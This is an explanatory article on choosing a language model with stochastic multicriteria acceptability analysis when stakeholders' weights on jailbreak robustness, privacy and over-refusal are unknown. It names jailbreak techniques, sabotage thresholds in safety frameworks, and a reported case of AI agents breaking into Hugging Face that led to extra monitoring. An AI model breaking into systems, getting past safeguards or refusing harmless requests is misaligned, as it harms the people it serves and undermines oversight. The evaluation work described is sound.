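# Choosing an AI model to deploy when stakeholders' weights on safety criteria are unknown

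## The decision and why one overall safety score does not settle it

Multi-criteria decision analysis is the branch of operations research that studies choices among options that differ in several respects. An organisation choosing a large language model compares how well each candidate resists misuse, protects personal data and answers ordinary questions. Most methods in the field require weights, which specify how much each criterion counts. Stochastic multicriteria acceptability analysis (SMAA), a family of methods that three Finnish researchers introduced in the 1990s, can be used when the weights are unknown. The analyst tries many possible sets of weights and records which option ranks first under each.

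An official choosing a model to answer residents' enquiries may have a table with a row for each model and a column for each safety test, but no agreement on which columns matter most. The City of Amsterdam was in roughly this position. *From Values to Benchmarks* (Samson, Gornishka and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 30 models for Dutch governmental use and found none that was best on every dimension. *MÖVE* (Dalerci, Michael and colleagues, 2026) found the same with 39 models for the German public sector. It also reports that German public bodies rarely evaluate models systematically, and often rely on press coverage of new releases or on the country a model comes from.

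People readily defer to a single overall score. When Samson and colleagues interviewed 18 Amsterdam staff, from data scientists to policymakers, interviewees said that raw scores would incline them to choose the highest-scoring model and disregard others that might do equally well in practice and fit the city's other values better. A public body must also be able to justify its choice to decision-makers, oversight bodies and the public, as *From Global Benchmarks to Local Evaluations* (2026) points out. Having the highest score is a weak justification if an equally reasonable way of combining the criteria would have ranked another model first.

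### Criteria, weights and the weighted sum

A criterion is one dimension on which every candidate model has a score, with higher always better. A weight is how much a point on a criterion counts. The weights are non-negative and add up to 1, and a full set of them is a weight vector. A model's overall score is the weighted sum of its criterion scores, which is the sum of each score *s* times its weight *w*.

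overall score = *w*₁*s*₁ + *w*₂*s*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*s*ₙ

A plain average gives every criterion equal weight, so anyone who publishes one has also chosen a set of weights, even if no one discussed the choice.

Two models and two criteria are enough to show the difficulty. Jailbreak robustness is the degree to which a model keeps refusing harmful requests when someone uses tricks, such as role-play or coded text, to get round its safeguards. Privacy is the degree to which it protects personal information. Model A scores 98.5 on jailbreak robustness and 78.7 on privacy; model B scores 51.4 and 91.1. If jailbreak robustness has weight *w*, privacy has weight 1 − *w*, and the overall scores are:

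A: 98.5*w* + 78.7(1 − *w*) = 78.7 + 19.8*w*

B: 51.4*w* + 91.1(1 − *w*) = 91.1 − 39.7*w*

The two scores are equal when 59.5*w* = 12.4, which puts *w* at about 0.21. A ranks first above that weight and B ranks first below it. With the same models and test results, A scores 88.6 to B's 71.3 at a weight of 0.5, but B scores 87.1 to A's 80.7 at a weight of 0.1.

The ratio between two weights sets how many points on one criterion make up for a point on the other. A leads by 47.1 points on jailbreak robustness and B by 12.4 on privacy, so B ranks first only for someone who values a point of privacy at more than about 3.8 points of jailbreak robustness. The weighted sum also sets no limit on how far a good score on one criterion can make up for a bad score on another. Someone who finds B's 51.4 unacceptable whatever its other merits needs a minimum standard, which no choice of weights can provide.

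Some comparisons can be settled without knowing the weights. If one candidate matches or beats another on every criterion, and beats it on at least one, the second is a dominated model. Its weighted sum can never be the higher of the two, because no weight is negative. Neither A nor B dominates the other, which is usual among good candidates.

### Three models and three criteria

The scores of A and B are real. Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026), in *aiXamine*, ran 46 tests on 121 language models and grouped the results into nine scores for each model. Three of those scores, for three of the models, make up a small example:

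| Model | Jailbreak robustness | Privacy | Benign requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 98.5 | 78.7 | 82.3 |
| B | 51.4 | 91.1 | 94.4 |
| C | 90.2 | 69.4 | 87.9 |

The jailbreak score averages three kinds of attack: manipulative instructions, harmful requests written in cipher, and prompts that an attacking language model keeps rewriting. The privacy score averages four tests, which cover leaks of email addresses, leaks of personal details from court documents, recognition of requests for private data, and agreement with human judgements about what should stay private. The benign-request score measures how often a model answers harmless requests, including ones that sound dangerous. aiXamine labels that column "Over Refusal", although a higher figure means fewer needless refusals.

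The study's main table labels A as Claude-4.5, B as GPT-4o and C as GPT-5. The appendix lists the exact versions: A is claude-haiku-4.5 and C is gpt-5-mini, each a smaller member of its family. A buyer who read only the main table could easily credit a larger model with a smaller one's results. Deniz and colleagues last tested all three in November 2025, and newer models have since overtaken them. The three models are used here to illustrate the method, not as a guide to what to deploy now.

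None of the three dominates another, but dominance depends on which criteria are included. On these criteria, B dominates a fourth model from the same study, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which scores 49.7, 58.9 and 90.4. B no longer dominates it when all nine criteria are included, because Gemini 2.5 Flash is ahead on two of the other six, on one of them by only 0.2 points.

Suppose two people in the organisation state their weights. A data protection officer cares most about privacy, while the manager of the enquiry service cares most that residents get answers. A colleague proposes averaging their weights.

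| Weights on jailbreak robustness, privacy, benign requests | A | B | C | First |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data protection officer: 0.15, 0.60, 0.25 | 82.6 | 86.0 | 77.1 | B |
| Service manager: 0.30, 0.05, 0.65 | 87.0 | 81.3 | 87.7 | C |
| Average of the two: 0.225, 0.325, 0.45 | 84.8 | 83.7 | 82.4 | A |

The average puts A first, though neither person would have chosen it. *Using Multicriteria Methods in Environmental Planning and Management* (Lahdelma, Salminen and Hokkanen, 2000) warns that averaging can lead to solutions nobody wants, and that in general no single set of weights represents a group's preferences. The outcome here is milder, since A is both people's second choice and may be a decent compromise. But someone who saw only the bottom row would think A was the clear winner and would not learn that the two people disagreed.

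An equal-weight average of the three aiXamine criteria also puts A first with 86.5, then C with 82.5 and B with 79.0. But aiXamine's overall score, an equal-weight average of all nine criteria, puts C first with 81.8, then A with 80.0 and B with 78.0.

### Why the weights may be unknown

The most obvious reason is that stakeholders disagree about which criteria matter most. In Amsterdam, Samson and colleagues sent a questionnaire to an advisory board of nine experts from within the city organisation, and seven replied. They rated inclusion highest, with six of the seven giving it top marks, followed by factuality. The researchers also put similar questions to users of the city's internal chat assistant, and 429 answered. The users rated quality and factuality far above the other criteria, and rated inclusion and sustainability much lower than the board had. The researchers suggest that users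 may be less aware of the wider risks, but they did not investigate the cause, and they used the survey mainly to check that the list of criteria had no serious gaps. Another possible explanation is that users know the daily work better. The ratings do not show which group's priorities should count for more.

Such ratings are also not weights. A weighted sum requires knowing how many points of inclusion are worth one point of cost, and this cannot be worked out from ratings of 5 for inclusion and 4 for cost.

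Often no one has asked, or asking would not help. Lahdelma and colleagues drew on a decade of environmental planning in Finland, where the decision-makers were municipal boards of 5 to 20 people and councils of up to about 100, most of them with other full-time jobs. They list six reasons why an analyst may get no preferences at all:

- the decision-makers lack the time to study the problem;
- the analysts lack the resources to question a large group;
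- the problem is too hard for people to put numbers on, as when they must trade greenhouse gases against employment;
- people do not want to commit themselves early in a long process;
- they are afraid to state their preferences in public, because they will need votes from both sides later;
- nobody has settled who the decision-makers are.

Most of these also apply to choosing a language model, especially the last. The residents who will use an enquiry service are a large and changing group, and few of them will learn that someone chose a model for them. Even people willing to give numerical weights give different ones depending on how the analyst asks. Tervonen (2007), in *New directions in Stochastic Multicriteria Acceptability Analysis*, takes this as a reason to prefer ranges of weights to exact values.

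How the model will be used may also be uncertain. In *Testing AI safety when no benchmarks exist*, the Norwegian research laboratory Simula compared two models, Borealis and Google's Gemma 3, on scenarios from Norway's public sector. Borealis did better on healthcare and public services and had fewer critical failures overall, while Gemma did better on several scenarios about the Norwegian language. Even a local authority that is clear about its values cannot say how much each kind of scenario should count if it does not yet know what residents will ask.

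### Uncertain weights and uncertain scores

Scores are also uncertain, because a benchmark uses a limited number of prompts, an automated judge may misread an answer, and a provider may change a model without notice. *When No Benchmark Exists* (Gautam, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) notes that many languages and sectors have no labelled benchmark, and that organisations must compare candidates before one exists. More and better testing reduces uncertainty about scores, but not uncertainty about weights, which concerns what people value and how they will use the model. Even if every score in the example were exact, the data protection officer and the service manager would still disagree.

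Uncertainty about the weights interacts with uncertainty about the scores. If B's true privacy score were 88.1 instead of 91.1, the weight at which A overtakes B in the two-criterion comparison would fall from about 0.21 to about 0.17, and anyone whose weight lay between those figures would have picked the wrong model by their own standards. SMAA gives the weights and the scores separate probability distributions, so an analyst can see which is making a ranking unstable.

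### Choosing a model and releasing one

So far the decision has been that of a deployer, an organisation that picks from models other people have built. A developer deciding on a release often has only one model, which it can publish, restrict to vetted users, add filters to, train further or hold back. It can therefore change the model's scores. It also knows less about the weights, since its model may end up in a hospital, a school and a software company, each with its own priorities. Its legal position in the European Union is different too. Dalerci and colleagues point to Article 53 of the AI Act, which places transparency and documentation duties on providers of general-purpose models.

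A deployer and a developer can use the same arithmetic, provided that the rows of the developer's table are release options and each has its own scores. But a ranking doesn't show whether the top option is good enough. Finnish planners routinely list a "zero alternative", rejection of the whole project, alongside the proposals. A deployer can likewise decline to use any of the candidates, and a developer can decline to release.

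### Turning the question round

SMAA grew out of the same Finnish planning work. In 1994 and 1995 Helsinki was assessing how to develop its cargo harbour, and had 25 alternatives that combined shipping channels with railway and road routes. The analysts could not use the decision-makers' preferences, so they instead worked out the typical weights that would lead to each solution (Hokkanen, Lahdelma and Salminen, 1999, *A multiple criteria decision model for analyzing and choosing among different development patterns*). *SMAA* (Lahdelma, Hokkanen and Salminen, 1998) sets out the general method, which has measures for how wide a variety of weights supports an option, what those weights typically are, and whether the data are accurate enough to decide on. Tervonen traces the idea's first forerunner to work by Charnetski in 1973.

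Tervonen calls SMAA an inverse method because it starts from a model and finds which weights suit it, instead of starting from people's weights and finding the model that suits them. For A and B on two criteria, a line of algebra showed that A suits anyone who puts more than about 0.21 on jailbreak robustness. With three criteria, the possible weight vectors fill a triangle, and A, B and C each come first in a part of it. With nine criteria, the weight vectors can't be drawn, so the analyst samples them by computer.

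The 1998 version counted only first places. With the weights of the two people in the example, A would have scored zero, although both rank it second. *SMAA-2* (Lahdelma and Salminen, 2001) extended the analysis to every rank so that it could identify good compromises as well as options that a few people strongly favor.

Lahdelma and colleagues write that, without any information on preferences, an analysis using their method will not normally produce a single solution. It shortens the list of options and describes the priorities that would favor each remaining one, and the decision-makers then choose among them. The researchers found that this was not a great drawback, since decision-makers often disliked the idea of a method making the decision for them.

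## Choosing the candidates, the criteria and the minimum standards

SMAA starts from a table of scores, so before sampling any weights, the organisation has to decide which models go in the rows, which tests go in the columns, and which scores are too low to accept. Any one of these decisions alone can determine the result.

### A candidate is more than a model name

Users deal with a particular version of a model, reached through a particular service, with the organisation's instructions, input and output filters, and settings such as how long the model reasons before it answers. All of these can change the scores, so *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* (Reynolds, 2026) ties a test result to a configured system. Each change to the setup requires new evidence, because a new version may behave differently, new software around the model may change what the right response is, and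 a new prompt for the automated judge changes the measurement.

A candidate is a model together with its safeguards and settings, so one model in two configurations counts as two candidates. Developers describe their products in similar terms. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* lists alignment training, isolated test environments, blocking safeguards and monitoring as parts of one system. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that whether anyone can misuse an AI system for a cyberattack depends on the developer's safeguards and how the developer tests them.

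The scores in the running example are for candidates in this sense. Deniz and colleagues left the providers' content filters on because users encounter the models with those filters. They set the models to give their least random answers and capped the length of each answer. A's 98.5 on jailbreak robustness therefore applies to claude-haiku-4.5 with those filters and settings in November 2025. A city that reached the same model through a service with different filters would have to test it again.

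Each variant of a model also needs its own row. Llama 3.1-8B, a small open-weight model from Meta, scores 56.9 on adversarial robustness, which measures whether small hostile changes to a text mislead the model. A version retrained to imitate the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 scores 2.6. A buyer who compared only their scores on benign requests, 90.3 and 89.2, would miss this drop.

Settings also affect whether a candidate is practical. *Capital Markets LLM Reliability Score (CM-LRS)* (Ahuja, 2026) compared four models on investment-banking documents and listed each one's version, access route and, for GPT-5.5, reasoning effort. At high effort, GPT-5.5 averaged 84 seconds per call, compared with 18 for Claude Opus 4.7. The longer delay might be acceptable to an analyst preparing a memo, but probably not to a resident waiting for an answer.

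The list of candidates can start very long. Joonbakhsh, Adalı and colleagues (2026), in *HugSelect*, built a tool that ranks 71,274 models from the public repository Hugging Face, using a weighted sum so that users can see what each criterion contributed. They point out that a buyer may have to compare fine-tuned variants, compressed copies, licences and hardware needs. Such a search is useful for finding candidates but is a poor source of safety scores, because its evidence on quality comes from community discussions. Licence, language and hardware requirements then shorten the list, often to a handful. Ahuja kept to four models that a regulated buyer would realistically consider. No choice of weights can bring back a model excluded at this stage, so the reasons for excluding it should be recorded.

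### Choosing the criteria

A criterion should matter to the deployment, have a comparable score for every candidate, and not repeat another criterion.

Relevance to the deployment rules out more test results than one might expect. Code security makes up a ninth of aiXamine's overall score, but an enquiry service writes no software. All the aiXamine tests are in English, which limits what a Dutch or Norwegian authority can learn from them. An average score can also hide large differences between categories. Within a benign-request test, the gap between a model's best and worst category is 41.1 points on average, and within a jailbreak test it is 47.0. If residents mostly ask about health, the organisation should look at how often each model refuses health questions.

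Scores are comparable only if they come from the same tests run under the same conditions. When a candidate lacks a score, the organisation can run the missing test, drop the criterion or drop the candidate. Filling the gap with a figure from the developer's own report would mean comparing results from two different procedures.

Repetition is harder to spot, but correlations help to find it. A correlation of 1 means two scores rise together in a perfect straight line, −1 means one falls in a perfect straight line as the other rises, and 0 means there is no straight-line pattern. Deniz and colleagues calculated correlations across the models they tested. In the following table, higher scores are better on every criterion.

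| Pair of criteria | Correlation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination and code security | 0.73 | 0.62 to 0.81 |
| Privacy and safety alignment | 0.38 | 0.20 to 0.54 |
| Benign requests and safety alignment | −0.22 | −0.40 to −0.02 |
| Benign requests and jailbreak robustness | −0.39 | −0.54 to −0.20 |

Models that invent fewer facts also tend to write safer code, and the researchers suggest that both improve with a model's core capabilities. An organisation exposed to both risks should still keep both columns, because a false statement about a benefit claim and a security hole in a program harm different people. Double counting occurs when two columns record the same harm. To check for it, an organisation can imagine a model improving on one column while the other stays the same, and ask whether anyone affected would be better off.

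Double counting can change the winner. In the example, equal weights on the three criteria put A first and B last. If an analyst entered the four tests behind the privacy score as separate criteria and weighted all six criteria equally, privacy would carry four-sixths of the total weight. B would then come first with 85.0, ahead of A with 82.6 and C with 76.0. Sampling the weights evenly does not remove this problem.

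The correlation of −0.39 is a reason to keep both criteria. Models that refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more harmless ones, which Deniz and colleagues describe as a "safety tax". If the table left out benign requests, a model that refused almost everything would look excellent. The correlation is only moderate, and C does fairly well on both criteria, but none of the 20 models with the highest overall scores reaches 90 on both. Eight of them reach 90 on jailbreak robustness and five on benign requests.

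Privacy is nearly unrelated to the other eight criteria. Its correlations with them average 0.13 in absolute value, and six of the eight are too weak to distinguish from zero, so no other safety score can substitute for it. For example, Qwen3.5-27B has the highest jailbreak score in the study's main table, 99.5, but its privacy score is 48.4. The clearest exception is the correlation of 0.38 with safety alignment, the criterion that covers plainly harmful requests. This may be because both criteria reward refusals, since one of the privacy tests checks whether a model declines to reveal personal data.

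These figures describe a large and varied set of models, and may not hold for a shortlist. Among A, B and C, the model with the best privacy score has by far the worst jailbreak score. The three score almost the same on safety alignment (97.0, 97.5 and 95.6), so adding that column would barely change the differences between their weighted sums unless the analyst rescaled the scores to spread them out. The column could still be used to check that no candidate falls below an acceptable level.

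### How a good score can hide a dangerous one

A weighted sum lets a good score make up for a bad one. This is called compensation, and people often want it. Most people would accept a few more needless refusals in return for much better privacy. Compensation becomes a problem when the bad score is a dangerous one. Under the data protection officer's weights, B ranks first even though it resists only about half of the jailbreak attempts, and it would still rank first if its jailbreak score fell to 29.

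Ahuja's scoring system has the same weakness but includes a remedy. It rates a model's output from 0 to 5 on seven dimensions, where 0 means unusable, for example because the model made something up. An output with six 5s and one 0 averages 4.3, which is above the 4.0 that Ahuja recommends for high-stakes regulated work. Ahuja therefore also requires at least 3 on every dimension and treats any 0 or 1 as disqualifying. Since 0 and 1 are already below 3, the second rule only matters if the minimum of 3 applies to an average over many documents and the disqualification applies to each document.

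A minimum standard removes candidates before anyone calculates a weighted sum. The standards in the next table are invented, but the scores and the two people's weights come from the running example.

| Minimum standards | Models left | Data protection officer's choice | Service manager's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | A, B, C | B | C |
| Jailbreak robustness 50 | A, B, C | B | C |
| Jailbreak robustness 60 | A, C | A | C |
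| Jailbreak robustness 60, privacy 70 | A | A | A |
| Jailbreak robustness 60, privacy 70, benign requests 85 | None | None | None |

A jailbreak standard of 50 changes nothing, because B passes with 51.4. A standard of 60 excludes B, and the data protection officer has to settle for A. C scores 69.4 on privacy, so a privacy standard of 70 excludes it, while a standard of 69 would not. With B and C both excluded, the two people no longer disagree, but only because A is the only model left, so whoever chose 70 instead of 69 has made the decision and sampling weights would be pointless.

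Each minimum standard needs a justification that doesn't come from the table. A jailbreak standard of 60 allows about 40 in every 100 test attempts to succeed, while a standard of 95 would immediately eliminate every candidate except A. An organisation that expects few attacks and gives its model no access to personal records might defend 60, but one that connects the model to residents' files would struggle to.

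High scores can also compensate for low ones within a criterion, and a minimum standard on the average does not prevent this. B's hallucination score of 77.5 is the average of seven tests, and B scores 36.9 on one of them. If the failure of concern would show up in a single test, the minimum standard should apply to that test.

### Thresholds in developers' safety frameworks

The companies that build the most capable models do not use weighted sums for the gravest risks. On 2 December, Anthropic (2026) still listed as current the version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July. The policy's central table sets a separate threshold and separate safeguards for each of four dangers: help with known kinds of chemical or biological weapons, help with novel ones, sabotage by misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and the automation of research in sensitive fields.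 Staying well below three of the thresholds does not offset crossing the fourth.

These thresholds mark levels of capability at which a model requires stronger protection, whereas the minimum standards in the example set the least protection that is acceptable. An evaluator can use both if the candidate is the model with its safeguards, since a very capable model may be acceptable in some configurations but not others.

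OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework v2* (April 2025) similarly sets a measurable threshold in each risk area and commits the company not to deploy a model that crosses it until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. In August 2026, after its agents had broken into Hugging Face, OpenAI had early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level in cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company responded by pausing one kind of training for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, holding its largest planned run for longer, tightening isolation, and monitoring all of Astra's work with tools. The company estimated that its monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored.

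OpenAI confirmed the rating on 1 September. According to *Path to Astra*, the model can, with the right tools and access, find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. This one risk area was enough to trigger stronger safeguards, whatever the model's results in other areas.

These frameworks still involve judgement and trade-offs. Anthropic admits that it cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold. It recommends that the industry make a "strong argument" for safety, but notes that developers may differ on what counts as one. It also no longer promises to carry out its industry recommendations regardless of what competitors do. In its risk reports, it weighs whether a model's benefits justify its risks. OpenAI is rewriting its framework now that models are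 approaching or reaching the critical levels, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The changes announced so far add safeguards, but a threshold still constrains a company only to the extent that the company has committed to act when a model crosses it.

### When a minimum standard is worth having

The case for minimum standards is that benefits elsewhere should not offset some harms. Better answers for a thousand residents do not make up for the harm to the one whose address the model gave to a violent former partner. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) similarly asks whether the most dangerous AI capabilities should be off-limits altogether. Minimum standards also help when weights are unknown. People who cannot agree how much privacy counts may still agree on what level of privacy is too low, and that standard then applies whatever the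 weights are.

One drawback of a minimum standard is that a tiny difference in score can decide whether a candidate passes. C fails on privacy with 69.4 but would pass with 70.0, a difference that no resident would notice. Rankings can also depend on small differences, and the service manager prefers C to A by only 0.7 points. If a candidate narrowly fails, the organisation can still add a filter and test the result as a new candidate, or consider a restricted release.

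The analyst can set a minimum standard for jailbreak robustness and also keep it in the weighted sum, which answers another complaint, that a standard gives no credit for scores above it. A and C both pass a jailbreak standard of 60, one with 98.5 and the other with 90.2, and the difference still counts in the sum. Recording only which models passed does lose information. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a commentary on the 2025 revision, regrets that OpenAI dropped its "Low" and "Medium" levels and kept only "High" and "Critical", because the full scale had helped in thinking about how dangerous different models were. Publishing the scores next to the verdicts avoids this loss.

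Errors in the scores are a more serious difficulty. Ahuja had four language models judge the same outputs. Three gave GPT-5.5 averages between 4.19 and 4.44, and the fourth gave it 3.38, so whether it cleared 4.0 depended on the judge. The organisation can retest any candidate close to the standard. For a severe harm, it can also require the whole margin of error to lie above the standard, so that the public doesn't bear the risk of an uncertain score. Neither step corrects a badly chosen standard. Reynolds accepts pass/fail labels when a justified decision rule is applied to a sufficiently stable quantity, but warns that stability alone does not justify a threshold.

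These arguments favour setting only a few minimum standards, for harms that are severe and hard to undo. A deployer can start from OpenAI's 2025 framework. Under it, a capability counts as relevant only if its risk is plausible, measurable, severe, novel and irreversible, according to the technology news site The Decoder. The deployer can drop the novelty test, because a leak of personal data is harmful even though the risk is familiar. For the enquiry service, the other four tests would support standards on privacy and jailbreak robustness, but not on refusals of benign requests, because a resident whom the model wrongly turns away can usually telephone.

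### What to write down before seeing the scores

Anyone who knows the scores can choose a standard that removes a disliked candidate, as the step from 69 to 70 does to C. Many scores are public, so complete ignorance is rarely possible, but the organisation can still date and sign its rules before it puts the table together. They should cover:

- what the model will do, for whom and in which languages, and what systems and data it will be able to reach;
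- each candidate's exact version, provider, access route, filters, instructions and reasoning setting, and the reason for excluding any model that people might expect to find on the list;
- the harm or benefit behind each criterion, the tests that measure it, how they combine into one score, and why no other criterion already covers it;
- what to do when a candidate has no score on a criterion;
- each minimum standard, the reason for its level, and whether it applies to an average or to every test;
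- how to treat a score whose margin of error crosses the line;
- what the testers will keep from each run, which in Ahuja's study included the prompt, the model version, the raw output, a one-sentence reason for each score and the time;
- what happens if no candidate passes;
- who may change these rules once the scores are known, and where that person must record the change and the reason for it.

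## Sampling weights and calculating the indices

Once the table of scores is complete, an analyst can work out which priorities favour each model. The simplest calculation takes the scores of A, B and C as exact, keeps them on their original scales of 0 to 100, and treats every possible weight vector as equally likely. It sets no minimum standards, so all three models remain candidates.

### The weight space and the ranks

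The weights on jailbreak robustness (*j*), privacy (*p*) and benign requests (*r*) add up to 1, so any two of them fix the third. The possible combinations therefore form a triangle, called the weight space. Each corner represents someone who cares about only one criterion, and the centre represents equal weights. Someone on an edge gives no weight to one of the criteria. With four criteria the weight space is a tetrahedron, and with *n* criteria it has *n* − 1 dimensions. Mathematicians call these shapes simplexes.

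Write *u*(*i*, *w*) for the weighted sum of model *i* at a weight vector *w*. The model's rank is one more than the number of models that score higher:

rank(*i*, *w*) = 1 + the number of models *h* with *u*(*h*, *w*) > *u*(*i*, *w*)

At the data protection officer's weights, for example, no model scores higher than B, one scores higher than A and two score higher than C, so B ranks first, A second and C third. Two models with equal sums share a rank. Unless their scores are identical on every criterion, this happens only along a line on the triangle, which has no area, so ties don't affect the indices.

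The weight vectors that give model *i* the rank *q* form a region of the weight space, *W*(*i*, *q*). SMAA's indices measure the size and position of these regions.

### Three indices

The analyst draws weights from a probability density *f*(*w*). When *f* is constant, the draws cover the weight space evenly, and a region's probability is its share of the total area (or volume, with more criteria). The table gives each index as an integral and as a count over *K* sampled weight vectors.

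| Index | As an integral | As a count |
|---|---|---|
| Rank acceptability *b*(*i*, *q*) | ∫ *f*(*w*) d*w* over *W*(*i*, *q*) | samples in which *i* has rank *q*, divided by *K* |
| Central weights *c*(*i*) | ∫ *w* *f*(*w*) d*w* over *W*(*i*, 1), divided by *b*(*i*, 1) | sum of the weight vectors that put *i* first, divided by the number of them |
| Pairwise winning share *v*(*i*, *h*) | ∫ *f*(*w*) d*w* over all *w* with *u*(*i*, *w*) > *u*(*h*, *w*) | samples in which *i* outscores *h*, divided by *K* |

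Rank acceptability measures how wide a range of priorities gives a model a certain rank. Without ties, rank acceptabilities add up to 100% across all ranks for any one model and across all models for any one rank, so the analyst can quickly check the arithmetic.

A model's central weights represent the preferences of its average supporter. Pelegrina and Pelissari (2026), in *A fairness-aware extension of Stochastic Multicriteria Acceptability Analysis for ranking*, state that they are the average of only the sampled weight vectors that put the model first. A model that never comes first therefore has no central weights. Using the wrong divisor is a common mistake. Tervonen describes the algorithm as dividing the summed weights by the total number of draws, although his formula correctly divides by the first-rank share as well. If a model's central weights do not add up to 1, the divisor is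 wrong.

When the scores are fixed, a model always comes first at its own central weights. If it has the highest weighted sum under two weight vectors, it also has the highest under any mixture of them, because the sums mix in the same proportions. Mixing the weights of the data protection officer and the service manager produced a new winner only because their original weights had different winners. Tervonen notes that a model can fail to come first at its central weights in SMAA-3, a variant that replaces the weighted sum with a non-linear rule. The analyst then uses the nearest weight vector that puts the model first.

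The pairwise winning share depends only on the two models being compared. SMAA has another index, the confidence factor, which matters only when the scores contain errors.

### Drawing weights evenly

Drawing three random numbers between 0 and 1 and dividing each by their total gives weights that are not spread evenly over the triangle. Many more triples of numbers lead to a point near the centre than to a point near a corner, so the centre receives 27 times as many points per unit of area as the corners. An analyst who used this shortcut would unintentionally favour balanced priorities.

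*Generate uniform data in a simplex* (Wicklin, 2012) gives a method that works for any number of criteria. A computer draws one number per criterion from the exponential distribution, which produces many small numbers and a few large ones, and divides each by their total. For each draw, it takes a random number between 0 and 1 and calculates minus its natural logarithm, so 0.657 becomes 0.42.

*Bipartite entanglement of large quantum systems* (2012), a physics paper that uses the same method, derives why the resulting weights are evenly distributed. The density of a single exponential draw *y* is e⁻ʸ. For three independent draws, the product of the densities is e raised to the power −(*y*₁ + *y*₂ + *y*₃), which depends only on the total. All triples with the same total are therefore equally likely, and dividing each draw by the total spreads them evenly over the weight space.

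Tervonen uses another method, which gives the same distribution. The analyst draws *n* − 1 random numbers between 0 and 1, sorts them, and adds 0 at the start and 1 at the end. The gaps between neighbours are the weights. With three criteria, drawing 0.21 and 0.71 gives weights of 0.21, 0.50 and 0.29. A third method, usually available in statistical software, is to sample from the Dirichlet distribution, the usual probability distribution for weight vectors. With all its parameters set to 1, it is the even distribution, as *Generating Random Vectors satisfying Linear and Nonlinear Constraints* (2025) explains.

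### The algorithm

The whole calculation is a loop with a few tallies:

1. Draw a weight vector by one of these methods.
2. Calculate every model's weighted sum.
3. Sort the sums to find each model's rank.
4. Add 1 to each model's tally for the rank it received. For each pair of models, add 1 to the tally of the one with the higher sum. Add the weight vector itself to a running total for the model that came first.
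5. Repeat steps 1 to 4 until there are *K* draws.
6. Divide the rank tallies and the pair tallies by *K*. Divide each model's running total of weights by its number of first places.

Five draws are enough to show how the calculation works, though a real analysis needs far more. The exponential numbers in this table are invented to give round weights.

| Draw | Exponential numbers | Weights *j*, *p*, *r* | A | B | C | Order |
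|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.42, 1.00, 0.58 | 0.21, 0.50, 0.29 | 83.9 | 83.7 | 79.1 | A, B, C |
| 2 | 1.80, 0.30, 0.90 | 0.60, 0.10, 0.30 | 91.7 | 68.3 | 87.4 | A, C, B |
| 3 | 0.15, 0.60, 0.75 | 0.10, 0.40, 0.50 | 82.5 | 88.8 | 80.7 | B, A, C |
| 4 | 1.00, 0.40, 2.60 | 0.25, 0.10, 0.65 | 86.0 | 83.3 | 86.6 | C, A, B |
| 5 | 0.80, 0.70, 0.50 | 0.40, 0.35, 0.25 | 87.5 | 76.0 | 82.3 | A, C, B |

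A comes first in three of the five draws and second in the other two, so its rank acceptabilities are 60%, 40% and 0%. It outscores B in every draw except the third, so its pairwise winning share against B is 80%. Its central weights are the average of the weight vectors in draws 1, 2 and 5, where it comes first, which is 0.40, 0.32 and 0.28. Dividing by five instead of three would give weights that add up to 0.60 instead of 1.

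A leads by 0.2 points in the first draw and by 4.2 in the second, but each counts as one first place because the indices depend only on how the models rank.

van Valkenhoef (2024), in *Stochastic Multi-Criteria Acceptability Analysis*, documents a free package for the statistical language R, so an analyst does not need to write this loop. The package has separate functions for the sums, the ranks, the acceptabilities, the central weights and the pairwise shares, and its examples use 10,000 draws. Tervonen and Lahdelma (2007), in *Implementing stochastic multicriteria acceptability analysis*, found that the calculation took seconds for problems of typical size on the computers of the time.

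### How many draws are enough

A second run with new random numbers gives slightly different percentages. For a true share *b* and *K* independent draws, the standard error, which is the typical size of the deviation, is

√(*b*(1 − *b*)/*K*)

The standard error is largest when *b* is 50%. With 10,000 draws it is then half a percentage point, so about 95% of runs land within one point of the true figure. Tervonen solves the formula for the number of draws and finds that a margin of ±0.01 with 95% confidence takes 9,604. Because of the square root, halving the error takes four times as many draws. An analyst with 10,000 draws should round a result of 59.32% to 59%.

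The main reason for sampling is that the number of criteria does not appear in the formula. The alternative, a regular grid of weight vectors in steps of 0.01, has 5,151 points for three criteria but about 350 billion for nine. A random sample of 10,000 estimates a share equally well in both cases. Deniz and colleagues used that number when they sampled weights for all nine aiXamine criteria.

Central weights can need more draws, since only the draws that put a model first contribute to them. Tervonen's formula divides the required number by the model's first-rank acceptability. For C, which comes first in 4.8% of the weight space, a margin of ±0.01 would take about 200,000 draws. But the formula assumes the worst case, in which the weights that put a model first are as scattered as possible. The weights that put C first are all similar, so the roughly 480 such draws in a sample of 10,000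 are enough to estimate its central weights to within about 0.005.

If an analyst reuses the same weight vectors after changing something, such as the list of candidates, any difference in the results comes from the change and not from new random numbers. The standard error measures only the error from using a limited number of draws. A million draws would reduce it to 0.05 percentage points but would not correct a faulty test score or a poor choice of which weights to sample.

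### The running example solved exactly

Three criteria are few enough to do without random numbers altogether, because every share is the area of part of a triangle. Subtracting one weighted sum from another gives the conditions under which each model outscores the next:

- A beats B when 47.1*j* > 12.4*p* + 12.1*r*
- A beats C when 8.3*j* + 9.3*p* > 5.6*r*
- C beats B when 38.8*j* > 21.7*p* + 6.5*r*

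Each condition corresponds to a straight line that cuts off one corner of the triangle. The piece cut off is a smaller triangle, and its share of the total area is the product of the fractions that the line cuts from the two edges meeting at that corner.

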